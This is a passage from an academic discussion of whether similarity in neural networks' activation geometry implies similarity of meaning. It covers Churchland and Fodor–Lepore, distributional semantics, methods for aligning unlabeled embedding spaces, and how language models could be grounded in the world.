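Churchland argued that if two networks' prototype points form solids of the same shape, the solids can be compared even when one network has more neurons. Fodor and Lepore take him to mean that if one person's axes are a subset of another's, the first person's concepts will reappear in the larger space. In their counterexample, one person's space has only three axes: hard to soft, black to white, and heavy to light. A second person puts rocks at the same place on those three axes, but also has an axis for animacy and thinks that rocks are much more animate than turtles. The two people hardly seem to have similar concepts of a rock, even though their concepts match perfectly on the shared axes.

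Invented numbers can illustrate what a distance method would do with this case. Suppose hardness, darkness and heaviness run from 0 to 3, with a rock at (3, 2, 3), a brick at (3, 1, 3), a pillow at (0, 0, 1) and a turtle at (2, 2, 2). The person with the extra axis, animacy, gives the rock, brick and pillow a 6 on it and the turtle a 0.

| Pair | Distance without animacy | Distance with animacy |
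|---|---|---|
| Rock and brick | 1 | 1 |
| Rock and pillow | 4.12 | 4.12 |
| Brick and pillow | 3.74 | 3.74 |
| Rock and turtle | 1.41 | 6.16 |
| Brick and turtle | 1.73 | 6.24 |
| Pillow and turtle | 3 | 6.71 |

The correlation between the two columns is only 0.12. Adding the axis changes the distances, so Laakso and Cottrell's method would not produce the match that Fodor and Lepore object to. Churchland's argument doesn't apply here either, because it requires solids of the same shape, and the two people's four points form different shapes. Fodor and Lepore's reading of Churchland, which they offered subject to correction, is wrong on this point.

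The example shows another problem with the method. The top three rows of the table are the same in both columns, so a researcher who tested only rocks, bricks and pillows would get a perfect correlation and never discover that one of the two people thinks rocks are alive. The columns differ only once the turtle is included. Any high score is relative to the inputs tested, and another input could always lower it. Fodor and Lepore call this "non-monotonic", meaning that a conclusion can stop following when more information is added. For example, Homer's concept of water was like ours in that he knew water was wet, drinkable and apt to freeze in winter. That doesn't settle whether his concept was similar to ours overall, because ours belongs to a body of theory that he knew nothing about.

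Using distances doesn't remove the problem of weighting either. If the rock, the brick and the pillow get 3 for animacy instead of 6, the correlation rises from 0.12 to 0.73. In a neural network, how much a unit contributes to the distances depends on how strongly it responds. As the pet network showed, one can rescale a unit and compensate in its outgoing weights without changing what the network does. So a researcher who uses distances doesn't have to name the axes, but still has to decide how much each should count, and the network's behaviour doesn't determine the answer.

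### Neural space and semantic space

Fodor and Lepore's main complaint is that Churchland answered the wrong question. They had asked how minds with different beliefs can have similar concepts, and he explained how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states. Each axis of what they call a semantic space stands for a property, and a concept's position on it corresponds to a belief about the things that fall under the concept. In a neural space, such as an activation space, each axis is a neuron, and a position on it is how strongly that neuron is firing. They say that asking when two neural states are alike is like asking what makes a vacuum tube and a transistor both amplifiers, which is an interesting question but has nothing in particular to do with meaning.

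Churchland wrote that researchers can tell whether two networks have reached the same cognitive configuration and can measure how alike they are. Calvo Garzón points out that measurement alone cannot settle what Fodor and Lepore had asked, which was what makes two concepts alike. Thermometers were useful long before anyone knew what heat was, but people already had reasons to think that the readings tracked heat.

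It doesn't help Churchland to say that thoughts are physical states of the brain. That would mean two brains in exactly the same kind of state may well have the same kind of thought, but it wouldn't show that they do when their states merely correspond under some mapping between a smaller space and a larger one. Fodor and Lepore doubt that corresponding states must even play the same physical role. Suppose a pattern of firing in a group of neurons makes an animal flee. If the same neurons, with the same connections to one another, were part of a bigger brain, the pattern might do something else or nothing at all, because its effects would depend on the neurons around it.

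They add that if kinds of content correspond to kinds of brain state, thoughts that overlap in content should overlap in brain state. All thoughts about red, from "that's red" to "I have decided to paint the cat red", would have to share some component. In 1999 they knew of no case where anyone had found such a component.

Shea thinks Fodor and Lepore are wrong to treat each unit as a dimension of meaning. If clusters of activation vectors carry the content instead, a network with three units and a network with ten can have the same contents. This is a good reply to the claim that an extra neuron must add a dimension of meaning, but it leaves the distinction between neural and semantic space in place. That distinction matters more, if anything, when the axes have no meaning of their own. Distances between points then measure differences in how strongly units respond, and we need a further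 argument to connect those distances with content.

Calvo Garzón tried to show that even a perfect match in geometry might not determine meaning. He started from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's story of a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit appears. The linguist could translate it as "rabbit" or as "undetached rabbit part", because wherever there is a rabbit there are undetached parts of one. Calvo Garzón imagined giving one network the foreign phrases "blanco gavagai" and "blanco gato", and another their ordinary translations, "white rabbit" and "white cat". A third network would get "white 99% undetached rabbit part" and "white 99% undetached cat part". The word for white is related to the two nouns in the same way in all three networks, so he expected all three geometries to match. Causal links to the world can't determine which translation is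 right either, since anyone looking at a white rabbit is also looking at 99% of one.

Churchland replied privately that the network with the strange phrases would have to master fractions, and parts and wholes, which would add kinks to its geometry. Calvo Garzón answered that ordinary English also includes those words, so a network that learned the whole language would have the same vocabulary either way. Neither of them had trained the networks to find out. Quine's puzzle applies equally to translation between people, so it is no special reason to distrust comparisons of activity. But Churchland had claimed that matching geometry is a criterion for accurate translation, and if Calvo Garzón is right about how the networks would turn out, that criterion would not be enough to choose between "rabbit" and its odd rivals.

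Fodor and Lepore ask Churchland for an argument that similar activity implies similar meaning. Suppose that all the states in one region of a network's activation space mean roughly the same thing, and that some method finds the corresponding region in another network. The argument would have to explain why the states in that second region have a similar meaning too. Shea has an answer for networks that give the same outputs for the same samples and form the same clusters, but it depends mostly on the shared samples and outputs. Two language models trained on different texts may not have so much in common. For them, someone still has to show that similar neural states have similar content, unless a word's meaning is only its nearness to other words.

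## The case that meaning lies in relations to other words

If a word's meaning is simply its nearness to other words, two systems that put a word among the same neighbours give it the same meaning. Fodor and Lepore then cannot object that systems with similar geometry might still differ in meaning. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, defend a view of this kind and apply it to language models.

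The case starts from the distributional hypothesis, proposed by linguists in the 1950s, that words with similar meanings occur in similar surroundings. The simplest way to apply it is to count how often words occur near each other. In one toy example, "dog" occurs 50 times near "paws", 77 times near "bark" and 3 times near "wing". The counts for "cat" are 48, 4 and 2, and those for "bird" are 0, 10 and 47. Each set of counts is a vector. Researchers often compare such vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine similarity is 0.61 for dog and cat but only 0.06 for cat and bird. Word2vec, a small neural network from 2013, produces word vectors by learning to predict words from their surroundings instead of counting.

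On the differential view, a word's coordinates matter only because they determine which other words are nearby. If a word has the same 100 nearest neighbours in two spaces, that is a reason to think both spaces represent it similarly, even if one has 300 dimensions and the other 1,000.

This removes much of the objection about choosing dimensions. Fodor and Lepore wanted a principled way to decide which meanings serve as axes and which get their place from the axes. But in a count model an axis records how often a word occurs near "paws", which is a fact about texts and not a meaning, and the axes of a trained network usually stand for nothing anyone can name. As with Laakso and Cottrell's method, rotating the whole space makes no difference. (Grindrod and colleagues say this holds for city-block distance too, the sum of the differences along each axis, but a rotation does change that.)

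Someone still has to choose the number of dimensions, since two words may be close in a space with N dimensions and far apart in one with N + 1. Grindrod and colleagues treat this number as a setting to tune. Too few dimensions lose distinctions, and too many are redundant, as a third dimension is for drawing a circle. Testing how well the model performs can identify a good number. This is sensible engineering, but it makes which words count as neighbours depend partly on task performance.

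They also acknowledge, but set aside, the more basic doubt that "dog" may occur near "bark" because of what "dog" already means. If so, the vectors are evidence about meaning but don't constitute it, and geometry and meaning are again separate things.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, take a similar position, drawing on the philosophy of mind. They point out that a postage stamp could be made of glass, too small to see, or a pheromone used by intelligent ants, so nobody can have learned the word by surveying the things it applies to. Its meaning comes mainly from its conceptual role, which consists of its ties to concepts such as "payment", "letter" and "delivery". On this account, finding out what a language model means requires examining how its internal states relate to one another. These relations are richer than nearness, because knowing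 that people pay for stamps and stick them on letters is more than knowing that "stamp" is close to "letter". Piantadosi and Hill also allow that a word's role can include reference to things in the world, though it doesn't have to.

### What happens when the text grows

The differential view is a form of holism, so it faces the objection that any new sentence changes the meaning of every word. Grindrod and colleagues reply that whether people understand each other depends only on changes in a word's distances relative to other words, not on changes in its position in the space. They built two pairs of models to see how large such changes are.

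The first pair of models used word counts. One covered Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which is about 522,000 words long but very repetitive, and the other covered the novel plus a Hemingway short story of just under 1,500 words. The second pair were Word2vec models, one trained on about 143 million words of Wikipedia and the other on the same articles plus the whole Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which added 21 million words.

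| Word | Uses in the original text | Uses in the added text | Nearest neighbours after the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| glass | 2 | 5 | None of the top nine remain |
| know | 1,405 | 3 | Same top nine, in the same order |
| atomism | 9 | 662 | Seven of the top ten remain |
| can | very common | very common | Same top ten, with the last two swapped |

The neighbours of "glass" in Stein's novel included "chandeliers" and "prisms". After Hemingway's story was added, they included "saucer", "waiter" and "table", because the story takes place in a café. The similarity between "know" and "understand" barely changed, from 0.95231 to 0.95284. All the meanings changed, as the objection predicts, but most changes were tiny, and the large ones came where a speaker might also say the word had acquired a new use. Grindrod and colleagues count this sensitivity as an advantage of the view.

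The result for "atomism" is less clear than the others. Its uses increased more than seventyfold, yet it kept most of its neighbours. Word2vec starts from random weights, so two runs on identical text give somewhat different vectors. The paper mentions this but doesn't report how much the neighbour lists vary from run to run, so it is hard to tell how much of the shift is due to the encyclopedia.

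A bigger limitation is that both tests compare a body of text with a larger one that contains it. More than 99% of the words in the second Stein corpus were already in the first, as were about 87% of those in the second Wikipedia corpus. The tests show that a single body of text can grow a good deal without disrupting its common words' neighbours, but not that two networks trained on separate texts would give a word the same neighbours. They also use models that give each word one fixed vector, whereas in current language models a word's vector changes with context.

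### How similar is similar enough?

Anyone who replaces sameness of meaning with similarity has to explain how much similarity communication needs. One of the two answers Grindrod and colleagues offer is that there is no threshold, because communication succeeds by degrees. Someone asks whether you like peas, you say yes, and they serve you marrowfat peas, which you dislike. The two of you had always understood "peas" slightly differently, but nobody would have called that a failure of communication if they had served a kind you like.

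Their other answer is that there may be a threshold, but researchers could find it only by watching people talk and noting when they complain of being misunderstood. The philosopher John Haugeland similarly proposed testing whether a strange object really plays chess by letting some sceptics play against it.

Both answers are reasonable for conversation, but in both the threshold would come from how speakers react, not from the geometry. A researcher therefore can't tell from a similarity score alone whether two networks are close enough in meaning.

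### Matching concepts without labels

Comparing neighbour lists also assumes that "understand" in one list is the same neighbour as "understand" in the other because the spelling is the same. This is circular in the same way as explaining a shared meaning of "cat" by a shared meaning of "mammal", and Fodor argued in 1998 that every account of similar content has this problem. The differential view could avoid the circle if the relations within each system were enough to show which item in one corresponds to which item in the other.

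*Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems* (Goldstone and Rogosky, 2002) describes a program that translates between two people's concepts. In its example, Joan and John both have a concept of mushroom but know different things about mushrooms. The program receives only the distances among Joan's concepts and the distances among John's, with no labels.

1. It creates a unit for every possible pairing of one of Joan's concepts with one of John's, and gives each unit an activation close to 0.5.
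2. It raises a pairing's activation if other pairings support it. Suppose Joan's mushroom is as far from her fungus as John's mushroom is from his fungus. Then pairing the two funguses supports pairing the two mushrooms, and the support grows as the fungus pairing itself gets stronger.
3. It lowers a pairing's activation if a rival is strong, such as one that matches Joan's mushroom with John's truffle.
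4. It repeats these adjustments, usually 4,000 times, and accepts every pairing whose activation is above 0.55.

The support for pairing Joan's concept $q$ with John's concept $x$ is

$$R(q,x)=\frac{1}{\min(m,n)-1}\sum_{r\neq q}\;\sum_{y\neq x} e^{-|D(q,r)-D(x,y)|}\;C(r,y),$$

where $D$ is a distance within one system, $C(r,y)$ is the current activation of the pairing of $r$ with $y$, and $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of concepts. The exponential is 1 when the two distances are equal and shrinks as they diverge.

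To test the program, Goldstone and Rogosky scattered points at random on a plane, copied them, and shifted each copy slightly. With shifts of about 0.3%, the program matched every point correctly in under half of the trials with three points, 74% of those with five, and 92% of those with fifteen. Larger systems were easier because each point had more relations to identify it by. But when the shifts doubled to 0.6%, the program matched all fifteen points only 17% of the time, which is still far better than guessing. Two people's concepts surely differ by more than that, and they aren't made by copying one set from the other, as the points were. The simulation therefore shows that relations can be enough in principle, but not that they are enough for people.

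Goldstone and Rogosky also tested the effect of information from outside the systems, such as a shared word or something both people can point at. They supplied it by starting one correct pairing at full activation. With fifteen points and shifts of 0.6%, the program got 31% of pairings right without this help. Correcting that one pairing alone would have raised the figure to at most 35.6%, but it rose much further because each correct pairing supported others. They concluded that a concept's links to the world and its links to other concepts strengthen each other, although philosophers usually treat them as competing explanations of meaning.

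Goldstone and Rogosky replied to Fodor that people need corresponding concepts rather than identical ones. John's concept of an alligator may be similar to Joan's concept of a crocodile, but the two don't correspond, because John has another concept that fits Joan's better. Correspondence is all-or-nothing, yet it doesn't require John and Joan to believe the same things. Goldstone and Rogosky acknowledge that knowing two concepts correspond doesn't tell us what either one means.

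### Translating between real networks

The same idea works on trained networks with thousands of items. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, a method for text embedding models, which turn a whole passage into a single vector. The method takes a million vectors from each of two models, computed from different passages, so no passage has a vector in both sets.

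vec2vec trains small networks that carry vectors from each space into a shared one and out again. The training rewards translated vectors that a second network can't tell from genuine ones, vectors that come back unchanged after a round trip, and translations that preserve the similarities between passages. To test the result, Jha and colleagues translated the vector for a new passage and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates in the other space was the vector for the same passage. For models built on different base networks, this happened between 82% and 100% of the time, whereas comparing the raw vectors directly almost never worked. Models built on the same base network also scored highly, but that is weak evidence, because their raw vectors already matched about as well without any translation.

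The translations were much worse on data less like the training text, which was questions and Wikipedia answers. On medical records, accuracy between models with different base networks ranged from 1% to 60%. With CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, accuracy ranged from about 0% to 72%. Training was also unreliable. When the base networks differed, only 3 of 15 random starts reached 80% accuracy in the time allowed. The main results come from the best of several starts.

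In *mini-vec2vec*, Dar (2025) got better results with a simpler method, similar in its basic idea to Goldstone and Rogosky's. The method groups each model's vectors into about 20 clusters, matches the cluster centres using only the similarities among them, fits a single linear map to these matches, and then refines the map. The map is nearly a rotation, so it changes the distances between vectors very little. The method found the right passage 96% to 100% of the time for every pair of models that Jha and colleagues used in their main test, in under ten minutes on an ordinary processor.

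This is the best evidence so far that relations alone can identify corresponding items in separately trained networks. But the two geometries don't have to be the same to identify the right passage, because a vector's true partner only has to be closer to it than the 8,191 alternatives. After the mapping, the average cosine similarity between a vector and its true partner was only 0.49 to 0.71, though Dar says the method lowers these figures by first subtracting the average vector.

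In October 2026, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues retested both methods in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*. They measured the share of candidates that were closer to the translation than the true match was, which is 0 for a perfect translation and 0.5 for guessing. Over ten pairs of text models, vec2vec averaged 0.41, not much better than guessing, while mini-vec2vec averaged 0.0003. The poor result for vec2vec fits its trouble with random starts. It is evidence against that training method more than against the idea, since mini-vec2vec, which is simpler, succeeded on the same task.

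Their own method, GeoWarP, also matched image models with language models, without captioned images to link them. Its average score over 21 pairs of models was 0.154, or 0.236 when the images and captions came from different collections. CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images, scores 0.0006. GeoWarP could generally match the broad kind of scene but not the particular picture. A few captioned examples helped a great deal, as Goldstone and Rogosky's anchors had. With 20 examples, GeoWarP did at least as well as five of seven rival methods did with 1,000.

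GeoWarP did best where the two geometries had the highest CKA similarity. But calculating CKA requires inputs that both models have processed, and Schnaus and colleagues know of no reliable way to tell from unpaired data whether two spaces are similar enough to align. A researcher who has only the relations within each space can therefore produce a translation but cannot tell whether it is right.

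Even when the distances between items in two systems correlate fairly well, it may not be possible to match the items. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* compares colour similarity judgements from people and from GPT-4. The judgements of people with red-green colour deficiency correlated at 0.67 with GPT-4's, but a program that had to match the colours without labels got about 1% right. Their correlation with the judgements of people with typical colour vision was lower, at 0.57, yet the program got 8% right.

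### When several matches are equally good

Sometimes no method could match two systems' concepts from their relations alone. Suppose each system has three concepts, all at a distance of 1 from one another. There are six ways to pair them up, and all six preserve every distance, so the relations give no reason to prefer one pairing. If each system also had a fourth concept, at a different distance from each of the three, only one pairing would preserve every distance.

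Colours arranged in a circle raise the same problem. If nine hues are equally spaced, turning the circle by one step moves each hue into its neighbour's place and keeps all the distances the same. Nine turns preserve the distances, counting the one that moves nothing, and each has a mirror image, which makes 18 perfect matches. In most of them, red corresponds to another colour.

Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, state the general result. Programs that match items by their internal distances look for the pairing $\pi$ with the lowest cost,

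$$L(\pi)=\sum_{i,j}\left(D^1_{ij}-D^2_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\right)^2,$$

where $D^1$ and $D^2$ are the distances within the two systems. Suppose that some reshuffling $\sigma$ of the first system's items leaves all of its distances unchanged. Then applying $\sigma$ before $\pi$ gives the same terms in a different order, so the cost is the same. The correct pairing can't have a lower cost than the reshuffled one, however good the program is.

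They confirmed this on a simulated ring of nine colours. Searching 64 times as hard made almost no difference. When the nine colours were placed irregularly, the search found the right match every time. Adding more hues to the circle doesn't help, because the larger circle can also be rotated. Varying the colours' brightness and saturation helps because it breaks the symmetry.

Real systems are seldom perfectly symmetrical. People's own judgements of nine such hues were uneven enough for the program to find the correct match every time, given enough searching. A set of 200 everyday objects was also far from symmetrical, and the vocabulary of a language is presumably even less regular. But near-symmetry can still lead to wrong matches. Xu and Kanan took 93 sets of activations from 12 vision models, split the units of each set into two halves, and tried to match colours between the halves.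 They got 75% of the matches badly wrong with the nine evenly spaced hues, compared with 2% with nine colours chosen to avoid symmetry.

A defender of the differential view can therefore say that in a large, irregular vocabulary the relations will usually single out one best match. That makes relations useful for finding corresponding words, but it doesn't show that they are all there is to meaning. If two people's colour concepts did form a perfect circle, the view would imply that one person means the same by "red" as the other means by "green". Most people would say the meanings differ because the two people use those words for different things. Pointing to a red object would reduce the 18 matches to two, and also pointing to a green one would leave only the right match, but neither object is part of the relations among the words.

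## The case that content depends on use and on the world

Pointing to a red object helps match two people's colour concepts because it links a state in each person to something outside them both. Several philosophers hold that content depends on such links, or on what a system does with its states, and that geometry contributes at most part of it. A thought experiment about colour shows where they disagree with Churchland and with one another.

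### Two worlds with red and green swapped

Suppose a network learns to name colours from everyday scenes. A second network learns to do the same in a world where red and green are swapped. Tomatoes there are green and grass is red, but people still call tomatoes "red", so their word "red" means green.

The two networks can end up with exactly the same geometry. Let $x$ list the light reaching the first network's inputs, with separate entries for red and green light, and let $P$ swap those two entries. When the first network receives $x$, the second receives $Px$. If the first network's input weights are $W$ and the second network starts with $WP$, then the signal reaching the second network's hidden layer is

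$$(WP)(Px) = W(PP)x = Wx,$$

because swapping twice restores the original order. Both networks therefore have the same hidden activity, make the same errors and receive matching corrections, so they stay in step throughout training. If the second network started from its own random weights instead, it should match the first about as well as another network from the first world would, since random weights favour neither colour.

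If distances alone determined content, the state that tomatoes produce would mean the same in both networks, although red light produces it in one and green light in the other. According to Townsend, Churchland thought researchers could match two networks' shapes without a common reference point, because there would generally be only one way to match them. But here the best match pairs a state that tracks red with one that tracks green.

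Matching without labels can work very well when the systems share a world. Townsend describes a 2012 experiment in which Raizada and Connolly tried to identify which of eight stimulus categories had produced each pattern in a person's brain scans. They tried every possible labelling and chose the one for which the similarities between patterns best matched those in other people's scans. This got 44 of 48 labels right across six people. All six lived in the same world, so their patterns had similar causes as well as similar arrangements, and the experiment couldn't separate the two.

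Someone who defends comparing meaning by the distances between points can answer by labelling each point with its cause, which Churchland's 1998 theory allows. Suppose that in the first network, the point for yellow is at distance 2 from the point for red and 1 from the point for green, and the points for red and green are 3 apart.

| Pair in the first network | First network | Second network, matched by object | Second network, matched by colour |
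|---|---|---|---|
| Red and green (tomato and grass) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Red and yellow (tomato and lemon) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Green and yellow (grass and lemon) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Correlation with the first network | | 1 | 0.5 |

Matching states by colour shows a difference that doesn't appear when they are matched by object. If yellow had been midway between red and green, both correlations would have been 1, and only the labels would have shown which state went with which colour. But a tomato is as much a cause of the network's state as the tomato's colour is. Both columns use causes as labels, so the defender still has to say which cause determines the state's content.

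### What a cluster tracks

One answer is that the network's task determines which cause counts. Shea (2007) explained how to find the content of a cluster of activation vectors in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*. A researcher looks for a property that the cluster's correctly classified samples share and that distinguishes them from samples in other clusters. The property must also be relevant to what the network's outputs stand for. For example, if all the photographs in a cluster happened to be taken on a Tuesday, the cluster wouldn't mean Tuesday if the outputs had nothing to do with days of the week.

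Shea attributes content to clusters because trained networks often classify new samples correctly. If a new sample falls in an existing cluster, the network treats it like the earlier samples there, even if it differs from every earlier input. This explains the network's success if the new sample has the property that the cluster tracks. For example, NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce written English, separated vowels from consonants in its hidden layer, although its training specified only individual sounds. If a sample falls in a cluster without having the relevant property, the network misrepresents it.

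Townsend also discusses a 2016 account by Azhar, which gives a formula for the information that a state carries. Azhar divides activation space into regions according to the output they lead to. The content of a region $y$ is the class of inputs $x$ for which this quantity is largest:

$$p(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Suppose there are five red and five green samples, and one region contains all five reds and one green. The quantity is about 0.37 for red and −0.16 for green, so the region means red, and the green sample in it is an error.

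On Shea's account, the state that tomatoes produce means red in the first network and green in the second, no matter how well the networks' distances match. If both networks had learned to pick out ripe tomatoes, the state might mean "ripe" in both. Since Shea doesn't count the arrangement of clusters as part of their content, the score of 0.5 in the table doesn't show that the networks' states for red differ in meaning.

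Townsend credits Jon Opie with the objection that networks process individual activation vectors, not whole clusters. Shea could reply that every vector in a cluster has the same content. But then the states for a vivid red and a dull red in the same cluster can't differ in content, even if they are far apart.

### Resemblance to a domain

O'Brien and Opie (2004), in *Notes towards a structuralist theory of mental representation*, allow for such differences. On their view, a network's states represent a domain roughly as a weather map represents the weather. Lines close together on the map stand for a steep change in air pressure. The map and the air share no obvious physical property, but the relations among the lines correspond to relations among the pressures. O'Brien and Opie call this second-order resemblance.

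A set of vehicles resembles a set of objects in this sense if we can match at least some of the vehicles one-to-one with objects, and match relations among the vehicles with relations among the objects, so that whenever a relation holds among the vehicles, the corresponding relation holds among the objects. In a colour network, for example, being closer in activation space might correspond to being more similar in colour.

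This kind of resemblance is very easy to find. We can pair any ten objects with ten activation vectors however we like, and call two objects "near" if their vectors are near. The vectors then resemble the objects. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) traces worries of this kind back to at least 1928, and notes that few theorists think resemblance is enough by itself to ground content.

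In the swapped-colour case the two geometries are identical, so resemblance alone can't give the tomato state different contents in the two networks. If the state means red in both, the second network misrepresents every tomato, even though it names their colour correctly by local standards. Both colours belong to the training domain in both worlds, so although O'Brien and Opie could say that a network represents the domain it trained on, something else has to determine which state stands for which colour.

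### Resemblance that the network uses

In later work, Shea kept resemblance as a source of content but required that the system exploit it. Williams divides this requirement into two parts.

The first is causal sensitivity, which means that later processing must respond to the relation among the vehicles. In one of Shea's examples, neurons differ slightly in colour, and their colours happen to correspond to a relation among things in a person's surroundings. The colours still represent nothing, because nothing in the brain responds to them.

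The second is success relevance, meaning the resemblance must help explain why the system succeeds at its tasks. Williams imagines that distances in a frog's activation space happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to the distances in its activation space, their match with the asteroids doesn't help explain how the frog catches flies.

Place cells in a rat's brain may meet both requirements. Each fires mainly when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to fire together. In some models of navigation, the brain uses these links between cells to plan a short route. If these models are right, the plan works because the links correspond to the layout of the places.

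On this view, too, the second network's tomato state represents green, because the network names colours successfully only if that state corresponds to green things. Distances between colours might also have content, but only if the network uses them. A network that only has to name colours may not need the distances, as long as it keeps the colour clusters separate.

Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, hold that a mechanism that represents must also be able to evaluate its information, for example by checking whether different sources agree. A typewriter responds to every keystroke but has no way to respond to what the text means. They think comparing patterns of distances can detect correspondences but can't by itself fully characterise a mechanism that represents.

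### Tests on faces and colours

Townsend tested several of these accounts on simple networks by adding two measures to Laakso and Cottrell's correlation of distances. One compares only the distances between the average points of the categories. The other compares the distances among samples within a category.

Townsend first applied them to networks that had learned to recognise people from photographs. One set of photographs showed 10 people and the other 15. The networks correctly identified between 91% and 99% of the test photographs.

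| Hidden units | Photographs | All distances | Between people | Within each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 people | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 80 | 15 people | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| 5 to 25 | 10 people | 0.83 | 0.07 | under 0.1 |
| 5 to 25 | 15 people | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

The smaller networks scored 0.83 and 0.74 overall, although they barely matched on which people were alike. These scores came mainly from grouping each person's photographs together. Shea can still attribute the same contents to these networks, but a high overall score is poor evidence that two networks have similar concepts in Churchland's sense.

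Townsend then trained 660 networks to classify the hue, lightness or saturation of colour samples. Across all samples, networks with the same task and data correlated at 0.78 to 0.96, compared with 0.07 to 0.57 for networks with the same data but different tasks. To test O'Brien and Opie's view directly, Townsend compared the average points with the structure of a standard colour system, in which hues form a circle and lightness and saturation each form a line. The correlations were 0.89 to 0.97. Townsend concludes that the results support resemblance theories over Shea's 2007 account.

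The results are weaker support than they look because much of the hidden layer's arrangement was already present in the measurements of light before any training. When Townsend averaged the raw inputs for each category, the distances between those averages correlated at 0.76 to 0.88 with the distances in the hidden layer.

Townsend also acknowledges that the networks don't explicitly use the relations between categories, and calls these relations "unexploited" content. On Williams's criteria, a resemblance gives a network content only if the network exploits it, so Shea could accept all of Townsend's figures without changing his view. A better test would rearrange the clusters while keeping them separate, and check whether the network then did anything worse.

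O'Brien and Opie had also suggested in 2006 that a network's weights resemble its domain. In their example, a network with three hidden units sorted three colours, and the weights leading into each unit formed a curve much like the average spectrum of one of the colours. Townsend found only a partial resemblance in networks with five units and five colours, and no clear resemblance in networks with 2, 3, 4 or 25 units. Given these results, the original example looks like a special case, although Townsend compared the curves by eye.

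### Models that learn only from text

The networks so far receive light or measurements of it. Suppose instead that two language models learn only from text, one in each of the two colour worlds. People in both worlds write that tomatoes are red and grass is green. The two bodies of text could be identical, apart from texts on topics like wavelengths, and models with the same starting weights would then be identical. Labelling their states with causes wouldn't distinguish them, because the immediate cause in both models is the word "red".

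*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) examines how a language model's states could be about anything outside the text. It adapts a problem that Stevan Harnad raised in 1990 about someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more unfamiliar symbols. A language model works with vectors instead of symbols, but it seems equally cut off from what the words refer to. People can interpret its output as being about tomatoes, but the problem is whether its states are about tomatoes without anyone's interpretation.

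Researchers use "grounding" for several different things, and Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five:

- Referential grounding connects a representation to things in the world.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to representations of sights, sounds or movements in the same system.
- Relational grounding connects it to other words or representations.
- Communicative grounding is the process by which speakers reach a common understanding.
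- Epistemic grounding connects words to a store of information.

Some argue that only referential grounding can solve the problem of how a model's states come to be about the world. Connecting the word "tomato" to an image of one isn't enough, because something must also make the image about tomatoes. They conclude that training on pictures is neither necessary nor sufficient. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) also treats the relation between referential and relational grounding as the most important for language models.

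If this is right, two text-only models with matching geometry may share only relational grounding. A similarity score can't show that they refer to the same things, or to anything. Real language models learn from text written in a single world, which makes shared reference more plausible than in the swapped case, but the score doesn't measure where the text came from.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some text-only models refer to things in the world, especially models tuned with human feedback. People judge these models' answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) questions what such grounding in the world achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière deliberately leave understanding aside and claim only that the models' states can be about the world.

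Williams explains why the type of training might matter. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people have heard yet. People are still most likely to complete "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw", so a model trained only to predict text succeeds by answering "Warsaw". The same answer is a failure for a model trained with human feedback to give true answers. If content depends on what counts as success, two models could have the same geometry but different content.

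There is some evidence that language models use relations that correspond to the world. Williams describes experiments in which Merullo and colleagues added a single vector to a model's activity, which turned the names of countries into the names of their capitals. The change had no effect in 37% of cases. Chen and colleagues found directions in two models' activity that corresponded to latitude and longitude. Pushing the activity for a city away from the city's true position made the models worse at naming its country.

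These results suggest that the models are sensitive to the relations, but not that the relations represent geography. The models might be using word patterns that happen to mirror it. Williams proposes changing a model's geometry to fit either the real world or the word patterns more closely, then seeing which change improves its performance more. Capitals would be a good test, because "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". Chen and colleagues tested only the match with real geography. They also scored the models on whether their answers were true, although both models were trained only to predict text.

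### Several vehicles in one model

Even when a model uses relations among its states, they may not be the relations a researcher measures. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that a transformer has more than one kind of vehicle of content, with some content carried by directions in activation space and some by distances between activation vectors as the attention mechanism computes them.

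These vehicles can also have different formats. Some are nominal, like an arbitrary number assigned to a token, where a small difference between two numbers does not indicate how alike the tokens are. Others are analogue, meaning that the structure among the vehicles matches a structure in the world. Mallory reserves "structural representation" for analogue vehicles whose relations the network uses in its computations. Attention makes this possible because it compares vectors with each other. Older recurrent networks compress what they have read into a single vector and do not compare vectors this way.

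An attention head compares vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$ by computing

$$(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j),$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are matrices of weights that the model has learned. Suppose that in one head both matrices keep only the second number in each vector. The head then gives (10, 1) and (−10, 1) a score of 1, and (10, 1) and (10, −1) a score of −1. In the full activation space, the first pair is 20 apart and the second only 2 apart, so the head treats the more distant pair as the better match.

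Another head in the same model might use the first number instead. Two models could therefore get a high similarity score because of distances that a particular head ignores, or a low score even though that head relates words the same way in both models. Comparing token numbers by distance would be meaningless. If Mallory is right, no single score can cover everything a language model represents, and a researcher who wants to compare meanings must first find out which relations each model uses.

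## What similarity scores such as CKA measure

Fodor and Lepore objected that measuring how similar two networks' states are gives no evidence about whether the states have similar meanings. To judge this objection, we need to know what raises or lowers the similarity scores. Researchers use several measures, and the same two networks can score 0.9999 on one and 0.5 on another.

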